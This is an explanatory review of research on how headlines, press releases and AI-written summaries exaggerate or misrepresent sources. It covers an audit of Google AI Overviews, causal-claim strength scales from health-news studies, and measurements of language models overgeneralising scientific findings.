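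Wei and Wan's students found that about a third of headlines were misleading, whereas Yoon and colleagues struggled to find enough misleading headlines in a random sample. The two groups used different news sites and different definitions of misleading. Yoon and colleagues looked for headlines that told a different story from the article, such as one that promised the benefits of yoga when the article was mostly an advertisement for a yoga class. The students also counted exaggeration. A program trained on transplanted paragraphs learns to detect a change of subject. It would probably give the air pollution headline a low score for mismatch, because every paragraph of that article is on the subject.

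Raters' politics can also affect their judgements. Yoon and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers about articles that the program had flagged from one conservative and one liberal outlet. Liberal workers saw less mismatch in the liberal outlet's headlines than in the conservative outlet's, while the other workers saw about the same amount in both. Anyone collecting labels for political summaries should therefore recruit raters with a range of views.

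### Learning to summarise from headlines

Early research on automatic summaries mostly used news stories, and programs that write headlines date back to at least 2000. News archives are convenient because almost every article already comes with a short text that somebody wrote for it. But training a program on these pairs assumes that every headline is a good summary. If a third of the headlines exaggerate, as in the set that Wei and Wan's students labelled, then a third of the examples teach the program to exaggerate. Scoring a summary by how closely it resembles the original headline has the same flaw, since an accurate summary of the air pollution article would lose points for including "environmental".

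Researchers' descriptions of each other's papers are a more careful source. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 of them from review articles, whose authors sometimes add a sentence to a bibliography entry explaining why the paper matters. Lyu and Ke paired each description, about 25 words long, with the abstract of the paper it describes.

Even these summaries can go further than the text they are paired with. One abstract is about locating a stretch of DNA that affects milk production in cattle. The researcher wrote that the paper shows how to map such DNA "in farm animals". The researcher had probably read the whole paper and may have had good reason to think the method would work in pigs and sheep. But a model that sees only the abstract and this summary gets an example of broadening a claim from cattle to farm animals.

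Lyu and Ke gave five open models the abstracts and the length of each human summary, and collected 178,105 summaries. The models stayed closer to the original wording than the human summaries did. On average, 33% to 40% of the words in the models' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 46% for the human summaries. The models also wrote sentences that were harder to read than the abstracts, by all seven readability formulas Lyu and Ke tried.

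A summary can reuse most of its source's wording and still be inaccurate. A model could copy a sentence about an earlier study from an abstract's background and present it as the new finding, and almost every word would match. A summary can also use new words without adding a claim, as when it replaces "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack". To find out whether the models exaggerate, someone would have to check the summaries' claims against the source texts.

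### 98,020 claims from Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues did this for AI Overviews. For 40 days from 13 March 2026, they ran 55,393 Google searches that were trending in the United States, collected the 7,583 Overviews that appeared, and downloaded the pages each one cited. Because an Overview has no single source article, they used its cited pages together as the source text.

xAI's language model Grok 4.1 Fast then split each Overview into claims. Its instructions were to put one fact in each claim and to replace words like "it" with the name of the thing, so that every claim made sense alone. For example, one Overview gave the dates and place of the 2026 NFL Draft in American football (April 23 to 25 in Pittsburgh), the times of the rounds and the channels showing them. The model split this into 13 claims, including one for the date and place, one for the start of the first round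 and one for each of several channels.

Two graduate students checked how the model split 100 Overviews into claims. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model had left out 273 facts, or about one in six. In the draft example, the Overview names ESPN as a broadcaster, but none of the 13 claims includes this. Facts that the model leaves out at this stage never get a label, so the support rate doesn't account for them.

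Some omissions were deliberate, because the instructions told the model to skip opinions, hype, advice and statements too generic to check, with "This is a major development" as an example. That is reasonable for a fact-checker, who can't look up whether a development is major. But it means an Overview could call a minor study a breakthrough and still have a perfect support rate. Anyone adapting the method to measure exaggeration should keep such phrases and judge them separately.

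The same model then compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and chose one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example claim from the audit | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (one page gave this time for the 2025 ceremony) | 4.4% |
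| Ambiguous | Cited pages disagree with each other | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page gave 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages described a flyby) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count the clear and vague claims as supported, which gives a support rate of 87,204 ÷ 98,020, or 89.0%. The other 11.0% consists of 4.1% that cited pages contradict or disagree about and 7.0% that the model could not find in the text it had (the parts add up to 11.1% because of rounding). The "omitted" label means that a fact is in the Overview but missing from the sources.

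The "vague" label matters most for exaggeration because it covers claims that are more specific than anything in the source. One example in the model's instructions is a claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera, when the source page mentions only "several hardware upgrades". A strict checker would mark the camera claim as unsupported. Counting all vague claims this way would raise the unsupported rate from 11.0% to 15.4%. That is probably too harsh, since some of them are sensible inferences, but it shows that the rate depends considerably on how "supported" is defined.

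The two students also checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts, one "clear" and one "vague", were too lenient. Most claims in the audit are labelled "clear", and one mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 24%, so a larger check of the "clear" verdicts would have been more useful than an equal number for each label. The main uncertainty is how many claims passed that should not have.

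Unsupported claims were unevenly spread across Overviews. No unsupported claims appeared in 42% of Overviews, compared with the roughly 22% expected if each of the about 13 claims in an average Overview had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported. Meanwhile, 205 Overviews had fewer than half of their claims supported, and 64 had no supported claims. A checker with time for 1,000 claims will therefore learn more about the overall rate by checking a few claims in each of many Overviews than by checking every claim in 80 of them.

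Overviews on health had the highest support rate, at 94.8%, followed by politics at 93.7%. Just over half of the searches were about sports, so the overall rate reflects sports more than any other topic. The credibility of the cited sites was only weakly related to whether the claims matched them, so a summary can cite a credible newspaper and still misreport it.

### When the checker can't see the source

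The 7.0% is the least certain of these figures, because a claim can seem absent when the checker lacks the right page. Xu and colleagues did not collect posts or videos from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which Overviews often cite, so the checking model had no way to find a fact that Google's model took from a YouTube video.

To see how much this could matter, Xu and colleagues looked at the 9,449 claims labelled incorrect or omitted. Of these, 5,658 were in Overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing posts and videos supported them all, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

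That assumption is too strong for the incorrect claims, because a cited page contradicts them regardless of what a video contains. A fairer lower limit removes only the omitted claims in Overviews that cited a social or video site. These were about 62% of the 6,840 omitted claims, and removing them cuts the omitted share from 7.0% to 2.7% and the total unsupported rate to 6.7%. Accounting only for missing posts and videos, the true total is probably between 6.7% and 11.0%.

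Some claims also looked unsupported because the cited pages had changed before Xu and colleagues downloaded them. Only 48.2% of the claims in the climate category seemed to have support, mainly because many of those searches were for the weather. The forecast pages were often downloaded hours or days after the search, so a temperature that was right when Google displayed it looked wrong. Searches about school closures had the same problem. Leaving out those and similar searches raised the support rate for jobs and education from 76.9% to 87.7%.

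A checker should therefore save the sources at the same time as the summary. Searching again later won't work, because the Overviews change too. When the same search produced an Overview on two different days, the two texts were identical in only 0.06% of cases.

### News answers judged by journalists

Broadcasters have run a comparable test with human judges. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

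The EBU and BBC reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. The most common kind was poor sourcing, such as attributing a wrong claim to a broadcaster that never made it, which affected 31% of answers. According to the news site The Sofia Globe, 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because 72% had sourcing problems. The other assistants each had sourcing problems in less than 25% of their answers.

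The 45% is not directly comparable with the 11% for AI Overviews, because the journalists judged whole answers rather than single claims, and one serious fault was enough for an answer to count. By a similar rule, 58% of the Overviews had at least one claim that Xu and colleagues classed as unsupported, though many of those claims were probably too trivial for a journalist to call significant. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a fault, even if the quality of each sentence stays the same. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of a fault, 23% of five-claim answers would contain at least one, compared with 64% of 20-claim answers.

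The share of answers with problems also depends heavily on how severe a problem must be to count. If minor problems count, 81% of the answers had at least one, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. On questions about BBC news, the share with significant issues had fallen to 37%, from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025. The assistants tested are now more than a year old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current assistants perform.

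The journalists' method can catch faults that claim-by-claim checking misses, such as an over-confident tone, which a companion guide from the EBU and BBC lists among assistants' faults. A checker who reduces an answer to bare facts may remove that tone before anyone judges it.

### A perfect score for a misleading summary

Suppose an article reports this invented study. Researchers followed 300 night-shift nurses for a month, and half of them took a 20-minute nap before driving home. The nurses who napped had 30% fewer near-misses on the road. The whole difference came from nurses who had slept less than five hours the day before.

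An AI system summarises it like this: "In a month-long study of 300 night-shift nurses, half took a 20-minute nap before driving home. Those who napped had 30% fewer near-misses."

A checker would split this into four claims, about the length of the study, the number of nurses, the nap and the near-misses. The article states all four directly, so the support rate is 100%. Yet a nurse who reads only the summary will probably conclude that a nap makes any drive home after a night shift safer. A nurse who had slept for seven hours would then stay at the hospital an extra 20 minutes for no benefit.

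Adding "but only nurses who had slept less than five hours benefited" would fix the summary. It would also add a fifth supported claim, but the support rate would stay at 100%. The formula divides by the number of claims in the summary, so facts the summary leaves out don't affect the rate.

Claim checking catches some missing qualifiers. The headline "Air pollution now leading cause of lung cancer" fails because the claim is false without "environmental". In the nap summary, the 30% figure is true on its own, but its qualifier is in the next sentence of the article, so a checker who looks only for a passage that matches the claim can miss it.

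The formula also rewards padding. A summary with four supported claims and one wrong one scores 80%. If the system adds five supported but minor details, such as the hospital's name and the month the study began, the score rises to 90% although the error is still there. Deleting a difficult but important claim can also raise the score.

One remedy is to list the important qualifiers in the source text and count how many the summary keeps. Another is to compare the overall impression that each text gives. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, tried this on news previews, which pair a headline with a picture. A model describes what seems to have happened and what it implies, first from the preview alone and then from the full article. If the two accounts differ enough to change the nature or implications of the event, the preview counts as misleading, even if every word in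 it is accurate. In one example, a preview suggests a crackdown on illegal actors, while the article is mostly about public concern that the operations were too aggressive and were affecting ordinary immigrants.

Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 to label previews in this way and kept only those on which both models agreed. The set has 6,000 previews, half misleading. Three people checked the 1,000 set aside for testing and found more than 94% of the labels correct. Leaving out the disputed cases makes the test easier than judging previews in practice, as it did with the thumbnails that Naveed and colleagues collected.

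The open models that Li and colleagues tested missed many of the misleading previews. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught 42% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones. A version that reasons at length before answering caught 71% but wrongly flagged 32%. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, caught 76% and wrongly flagged 4%. After Li and colleagues trained the small model on examples that included the two accounts and an explanation of how they differed, it caught 88% and wrongly flagged 16%. Newer models would probably do better without special training.

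Most of the misleading previews lacked some background, and relatively few changed the whole frame of the story, so many of them are easy to repair. Li and colleagues let their program add at most three words to a headline. For the nap study, the headline "Nap before driving cuts near-misses for night nurses" would need only one more word, "sleep-deprived", before "night nurses".

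## Grading the strength of claims

*Claim strength* is how firmly a statement asserts its finding. If a survey finds less dementia among coffee drinkers, "coffee might prevent dementia" and "coffee prevents dementia" both overstate the result, but the second overstates it more. A label of "supported" or "unsupported" doesn't record that difference. Researchers who study health news grade claim strength on numbered scales.

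The most influential of these scales come from a BMJ study by Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. To find out whether exaggeration in health news starts with journalists or with universities, Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases about published health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 national news stories about the same findings.

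*Preventing bad reporting on health research*, an editorial on the study (Goldacre, 2014), pointed out that judging exaggeration in general would be subjective. The coders therefore graded only advice, causal claims drawn from correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. Each paper, with its press release and news stories, took three to four hours to code.

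### The three scales

The causal scale has seven levels. The examples for levels 2 to 6 come from the study itself.

| Level | Type of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | States no relationship | (none) |
| 1 | States that there is no relationship | Drinking wine makes no difference to cancer risk |
| 2 | Correlation | "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" |
| 3 | Ambiguous | "drinking wine linked to cancer risk" |
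| 4 | Conditional cause | "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" |
| 5 | Can cause | "drinking wine can increase cancer risk" |
| 6 | Cause | "drinking wine increases cancer risk" |

A level 2 statement means the same thing if its two terms are swapped. For example, if wine is associated with cancer, then cancer is associated with wine. "Linked to" and "predicts" suggest a direction, so they belong in level 3. "Could" counts as level 4 because people mostly use it to mean "might", whereas "can" implies that the effect does sometimes happen. Sumner and colleagues used this scale only for observational studies, in which researchers record what people do without assigning them a treatment and can rarely establish what causes what.

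The advice scale has four levels:

- **0:** no advice, or only advice to other researchers, such as a call for more studies
- **1:** implicit advice, such as a remark that eating chocolate might be beneficial
- **2:** explicit advice to someone other than the public, such as doctors
- **3:** explicit advice to readers or the public, such as telling expectant mothers what to do

For research on animals, cells or simulations, the coders recorded who or what each main statement seemed to be about. The analysis used three levels: explicitly non-human, implicitly human and explicitly human. "New drug found for Alzheimer's" is implicitly human if the study used mice, because readers will assume the drug worked in patients. One paper described a gene in the developing teeth of mice, while its press release said the discovery might explain how errors in human embryos correct themselves.

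A second person coded 27% of the papers and releases and 21% of the news stories. Kappa was 0.87 for advice, 0.84 for causal claims and 0.93 for conclusions about people. Agreement was high, helped by long lists of example phrases and by instructions that Sumner and colleagues had revised after a pilot.

The rule for exaggeration is the same on all three scales:

a text exaggerates if L(text) > max L(s), over all relevant statements s in the source

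L is the coded level. For causal claims, the coders compared the strongest statement in the title and first two sentences of a release or news story with the strongest statement in the paper's abstract and discussion. They made no comparison if either text stated no relationship. For advice, they searched the whole release or story.

Using the maximum favors the shorter text. If a paper uses "is associated with" nine times and "increases" once, a summary can use "increases" without exaggerating. The result also depends on which parts of the paper count as the source. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), an AI model that rated papers tended to find stronger claims in abstracts than in discussions, except in the social sciences and humanities. A checker who used only the discussion would therefore probably find more exaggeration.

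### One finding in four texts

The first two texts below are real, with the levels that Sumner and colleagues gave them. The headline and the AI summary are invented.

| Text | Wording | Causal level |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Found "significant associations" between antidepressants and severe adverse outcomes in people aged 65 and older with depression | 2 |
| Press release | "New antidepressants increase risks for elderly" | 6 |
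| Headline | Antidepressants could harm over-65s | 4 |
| AI summary | Antidepressants can cause serious problems in people over 65 with depression. Talk to your doctor before changing your medication. | 5 |

The release, the headline and the summary all exceed the paper's level 2, so all three are exaggerated. But if the AI system had been given only the press release, the same summary would count as slightly cautious, because its level 5 is below the release's level 6.

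The summary's second sentence also scores 3 on the advice scale. The rule would count that sentence as exaggeration unless the paper also advised the public, even though most doctors would welcome the advice.

### Press releases and the news that followed

| | Advice | Causal claims | Conclusions about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases that exaggerated | 40% (85 of 213) | 33% (60 of 182) | 36% (38 of 105) |
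| News that exaggerated when the release did | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News that exaggerated when the release did not | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) | 20 (7.6 to 51) | 56 (15 to 211) |

The 40% in the first row is 85 of the 213 releases for which the paper, the release or a news story gave some advice. Those 85 releases, which exaggerated the advice, were 18% of all 462.

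The plain ratios are much smaller than these odds ratios. For causal claims, the plain ratio is about 4.5, compared with an odds ratio of 20. The interval around 56 is very wide, partly because only 19 of the releases that exaggerated animal or cell research received any coverage.

Journalists also added exaggeration. Of the news stories that made stronger causal claims than the paper, 75% followed a release that had already done so, but 52% made a stronger claim than their release. The usual summary of the study, that exaggeration starts in press offices, is therefore only partly right for causal claims. It fits advice and animal research better, where 30% and 25% of exaggerated stories made a stronger claim than the release.

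The study was retrospective, so Sumner and colleagues worked with texts that had already been written. It can show that most of the exaggeration was in the release before the news came out, but not that a more careful release would have produced a more careful story. Some findings may be so easy to overstate that a press officer and a journalist who read the paper independently would both write "causes". Sumner and colleagues do have other evidence that journalists relied on the releases, including the quotations and study details in the stories.

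The 2014 study worded its conclusion to fit its own scale. It says exaggeration in news "is strongly associated with" exaggeration in press releases, which is a level 2 claim, and that better releases "could represent a key opportunity" to improve the news, which is level 4. To justify a level 6 claim, researchers would have to change releases at random and measure the effect on the news, as a later trial did. The 2014 study also found no clear sign that exaggerated releases received more coverage.

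Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text. The results for causal claims were almost identical, with 82% of stories exaggerating when the release did and 16% when it did not. For animal research the figures were 72% and 9%. The share of releases exaggerating animal research had fallen from 36% to 21%, possibly because most of the universities had promised to be more open about their animal experiments.

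The advice result did not hold up. News stories exaggerated advice in 49% of cases when the press release did and 60% when it did not, a difference that chance could explain. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the scale was the problem. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much, and the coders would have to count that warning as exaggerated advice. The new scale also had no level for implicit advice, which could have contributed to the different result. Anyone grading AI summaries should probably record what the advice recommends as well as how direct it is.

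### Teaching a program to grade claims

At three to four hours per set, coding thousands of summaries by hand is impractical. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, used the coders' work from the 2014 and 2019 studies to build and test an automatic version. They matched 663 press releases with the abstracts of their papers and took the main conclusion from each. They also reduced the causal scale to four levels: no relationship, correlation, conditional cause and direct cause. Each pair then got one of three labels:

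- exaggerates, if L(release) > L(abstract)
- same, if L(release) = L(abstract)
- downplays, if L(release) < L(abstract)

The first group had 144 pairs, the second had 406 and the third had 113. Studies that count only exaggeration ignore the third group, although a summary that changes "reduces" to "might reduce" is also unfaithful.

Wright and Augenstein tried two methods. In one, the program reads both sentences and chooses a label directly. In the other, it grades each sentence separately and then compares the grades. The second method has a practical advantage, because the program can also learn from unpaired sentences. Wright and Augenstein had only 100 labelled pairs for training, but researchers had already graded 4,500 single sentences from other papers and press releases.

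Wright and Augenstein turned the task into filling a blank to get more from so few pairs. The model receives the scientists' claim and the reporters' claim, followed by an unfinished sentence about the reporters' claim. It learns to complete that sentence with a word such as "mistaken" for exaggeration or "preliminary" for downplaying. For claim strength, it completes a similar sentence with a word such as "estimated" for a correlation or "proven" for a direct cause. They trained several models on both tasks together and used them to label 7,741 more pairs, then trained a final model on those labels.

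The score was the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Always answering "same" would score about 0.25. The direct method reached 0.47, and separate grading reached 0.57 with 200 single sentences and 0.61 with 4,500. Part of that advantage comes from the test, since the correct labels were also comparisons of levels. The program can also misjudge a level and still get the right answer. For example, if an abstract reports a correlation and the release has "might cause", a program that mistakes the release's claim for a direct cause will still correctly answer "exaggerates".

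The program did best with correlations. It did worst when one sentence stated a direct cause and the other a conditional one, and it also did poorly when both stated direct causes. So it was weakest at detecting when a "may" had been dropped, which is one of the most common ways to exaggerate.

Inconsistent labels may be part of the problem. Wright and Augenstein treat "can increase" as a conditional cause, but *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) describes a set of 3,061 graded sentences in which "can" followed by a causal verb counts as a direct cause. Wright and Augenstein drew some of their training sentences from what appears to be the same set. If so, "wine can increase cancer risk" would have had different labels in training and in the test.

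People without long training also find the grading hard. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers with degrees in relevant fields to label 1,600 findings from papers, news stories and tweets. Their agreement (kappa) on causal claims was only 0.21, compared with 0.84 for the BMJ coders. The best program scored 0.57 on that task, and the best general-purpose language model, the now outdated Llama 2, scored 0.46 given the same instructions as the workers.

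Wührl and colleagues report that 54% of findings were described with a different causal relation in the news story or tweet than in the paper. That figure is probably too high. When raters agree so little, they will often label two equally strong sentences differently, and each such difference looks like a distortion. Combining several raters' labels, as Wührl and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A researcher could estimate the remaining error by including pairs of identical sentences and counting how often their labels differ.

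### Headlines and rewrites by AI models

Little research has yet applied these scales to AI-written summaries. The closest work either grades AI-written headlines on the four-level causal scale or compares how certain a text sounds before and after a model rewrites it.

In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) gave three models 100 abstracts about obviously coincidental correlations, such as the one between UFO sightings in Utah and US patents, and asked them to write catchy headlines. All three wrote causal headlines more often when the user wrongly described the relationship as causal. One example was "Will Smith Movies: The Surprising Force Behind Kosovo's Electricity Surge".

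*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) expanded the test to 1,000 abstracts. When prompted to act as a journalist, GPT-4o mini wrote headlines with a direct or conditional causal claim for 35.4% of the abstracts, Gemini 1.5 Pro for 28.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 17.5%. When prompted to act as a senior researcher, the models did so for 30.1%, 30.9% and 12.9%, respectively. The raters' kappa was at least 0.80, so people can apply the scale consistently to AI-written headlines.

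Carro and colleagues compare these rates with a 22% exaggeration rate in human-written press releases. The comparison is weak, because real health findings are plausible and these correlations were jokes. The study also doesn't apply the rule for exaggeration. Some of the abstracts already contained causal wording, so a causal headline for one of those could be faithful. Because none of the correlations reflected a real cause, the study tests whether a causal claim is justified more than whether it matches the abstract. The three models tested are also old now.

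*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent study, used a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to compare each original with its rewrite and choose which one stated the main finding with more certainty. The model wasn't told which text was the original. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the pair counted as a tie if the model chose a different text each time. Older programs that scored one text at a time had given nearly everything a high score, so they missed small changes.

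The models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers as if for The New York Times. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% and made 31.7% more certain. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 69.5% and made 49.9% more certain. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1% and made 15.1% more certain, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. The judge found changes in certainty in 23.9% of human-written news versions, though the human writers may have had other information and aims.

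Belem and colleagues also had five smaller or older models summarise 500 academic abstracts. Between 11% and 23% of the claims that the judge matched with the source became more certain, and increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. This comes closest to measuring claim strength in AI summaries, but it adds a matching step that they have not yet checked thoroughly against human judgements.

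Human raters often disagreed even about single sentences. In a test with 240 pairs and 129 people, agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. The model's answers correlated better with the average human answer (0.47) than a typical person's did (0.34), which makes the model a reasonable substitute for one human rater. Its rating of any single summary is still unreliable, so it is better suited to comparing models over hundreds of texts.

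The average change in certainty can also mislead, because increases and decreases can cancel out. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the original certainty, around 40% of the rewrites still changed it, but increases and decreases became about equally common, so the average alone would have shown almost no problem.

### What the levels leave out

The levels on the scale are in order of strength, but they may not be equally far apart. Suppose one AI system changes "associated with" to "linked to" in 40 of 100 summaries, a rise of one level. Another changes "associated with" to "causes" in 10 of 100, a rise of four levels. Both have an average rise of 0.4 levels, but the second system will probably mislead more people. Reporting how many summaries had each change is better than averaging the levels.

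The causal scale also mixes two qualities, the kind of relationship and the certainty about it. Wührl and colleagues describe a paper that confidently reported a correlation between parents' conversations about weight and unhealthy dieting in adolescents. The news version said that such talk "could" lead to eating disorders. This claim was less certain, but it rose from level 2 to level 4 on the causal scale. Belem and colleagues' method might count the same change as weakening. Grading the relationship and the certainty separately would record both changes.

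Readers may not notice all of these distinctions. According to Bratton and colleagues, participants in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) did not consistently separate levels 2, 3 and 4. When the researchers recoded the 2014 data to match readers' understanding, only about a fifth of the texts still exaggerated (Fradera, 2017, in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*). Under that coding, the antidepressant headline with "could" would no longer exaggerate, but the summary with "can" still would.

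Participants in Gershman and Ullman (2023), *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y. Even a faithful summary at level 2 can therefore leave readers believing that the link is causal.

Partly for these reasons, later studies often use fewer levels. Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018), in *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, graded German medical news in five categories. *Claims of causality in health news*, the later randomised trial, used only "strongly causal" and "cautious". Merging levels usually lowers the measured rate of exaggeration, because some increases in strength then fall within a single level, so rates from different scales are not comparable. A sensible compromise is to record all seven levels and merge them afterwards, which preserves the finer distinctions.

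The scale also has a ceiling at level 6. In the 2014 data, 64 of the 214 observational papers on the causal scale were already at that level, so nothing written about them could count as exaggerated under the rule. The problem is worse for randomised trials, which can often justify a direct causal claim. "The drug slightly eases back pain" and "the drug wipes out back pain" are both level 6. Grading summaries of trials would also require a scale for the size of the effect.

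Outside health and similar research, many claims don't connect a cause with an outcome. "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" is a comparison, and "US reverses foreign drone ban" reports an event. Researchers could write new scales for such claims, for example from "considers a ban" through "plans a ban" to "bans", and apply the same rule. They would first have to show that different people assign the same level to the same headline.

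## Measuring how broadly a finding is generalised

*Overgeneralisation*, or exaggeration of scope, means applying a claim to too many people. A summary can do this without changing the strength of the claim. For example, "the drug reduced pain in 40 men" and "the drug reduces pain" are both at level 6 on the causal scale for press releases, but the second seems to cover everyone who might take the drug.

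Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025) compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with their source texts to find out how often language models state findings more broadly than the source does. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts, and three of the ten also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles. Half of the abstracts came from four leading medical journals, including The Lancet and the BMJ, and half from journals such as Nature and Science. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its rates are a poor guide to current models. Anyone can apply its method to newer ones.

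### Three shifts in wording

The coders looked only at statements of results. They called a text's conclusion *generalised* if it contained a generic, a present-tense claim or a recommendation, and *restricted* otherwise. The examples below are invented, and each row changes one thing.

| Shift | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | Most patients benefited from the therapy | Most patients benefit from the therapy |
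| Quantified statement to generic | Most patients benefit from the therapy | Patients benefit from the therapy |
| Description to recommendation | Patients benefit from the therapy | Doctors should offer the therapy |

Peters and Chin-Yee give a reason for each code. The past tense limits a result to the people in the study, while the present tense extends it to the present. A generic leaves the number unclear, since "children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. Researchers may have deliberately avoided making a recommendation because their evidence was too weak.

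Their main example is a trial of the drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took metformin or insulin. The abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg "was superior to placebo" in controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks. The drug had no effect on body mass index. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omits the dose, the comparison with placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also calls the drug safe, which the abstract's conclusion did not.

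Two coders labelled every text. A third, who didn't know which texts were AI-written, labelled 100 of them, and kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. The paper's wording suggests that the two main coders did know, which could have influenced their labels in borderline cases.

### Counting gains and losses

The study has two scores. One counts the summaries that gained a generalised conclusion their source text lacked. The other is the net rise:

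net rise = generalised summaries − generalised source texts = gained − lost

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries of them. Forty-eight summaries gained a generalised conclusion and three lost one, a net rise of 45. The table gives the results for the six newer models when the prompt only asked for a summary. The last column gives the net rise when the prompt also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

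| Model | Generalised summaries | Gained | Lost | Net rise | Net rise with accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 | 20 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 | 21 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 | 69 | 73 |

The study's best-known result is that three models overgeneralised "in 26–73% of cases". This range comes from the last two columns, where the low end is DeepSeek's net rise with the simple prompt and the high end is LLaMA's with the accuracy prompt. These percentages understate the problem, because a model could only broaden the 80 abstracts that were still restricted. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of those 80, or 60%, and LLaMA broadened 89%.

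The paper also describes the summaries by ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 as about 9 and 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalised conclusions, but these figures are odds ratios, which make the problem look larger. ChatGPT-4o's summaries were actually 3.25 times as likely to contain one (65% against 20%), and LLaMA's were about 4.5 times as likely. No model could have exceeded five times, because one abstract in five already had a generalised conclusion.

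The net rise can also hide changes that cancel out, which makes a model look more faithful than it is. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 had a generalised conclusion, compared with 105 of the summaries by Claude 2, an older model. Ten of its summaries had gained a generalised conclusion and 13 had lost one.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the abstracts, while the Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. ChatGPT-4.5's place among the six is doubtful, because its p-value was about 0.047 and the study's stated significance threshold, corrected for multiple comparisons, was 0.025.

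The researchers also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. This is clear for LLaMA, whose net rise on the medical abstracts was 31 for the older version and 69 for the newer one. For OpenAI's models, it went from 30 (GPT-4 Turbo) to 45 (ChatGPT-4o), then down to 21 (ChatGPT-4.5). Claude's increased from a very low −1 to 11 and then 20. The researchers reached some models through a programming interface and others through a website, so they didn't always compare models under the same conditions. They suggest that training on human preferences may reward broad, confident answers, but they didn't test this.

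### Temperature and the accuracy prompt

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable next word. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 summaries at temperature 0 and found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half of the summaries at 0.7 had such a conclusion, about 19% of those at 0 would. Most people can't lower the temperature themselves, because chatbot websites usually don't offer the setting.

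The researchers also tried two longer prompts. One told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", a phrase that had improved accuracy in an earlier study of other tasks, but it made no significant difference overall. The other included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" and raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by 90% (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26).

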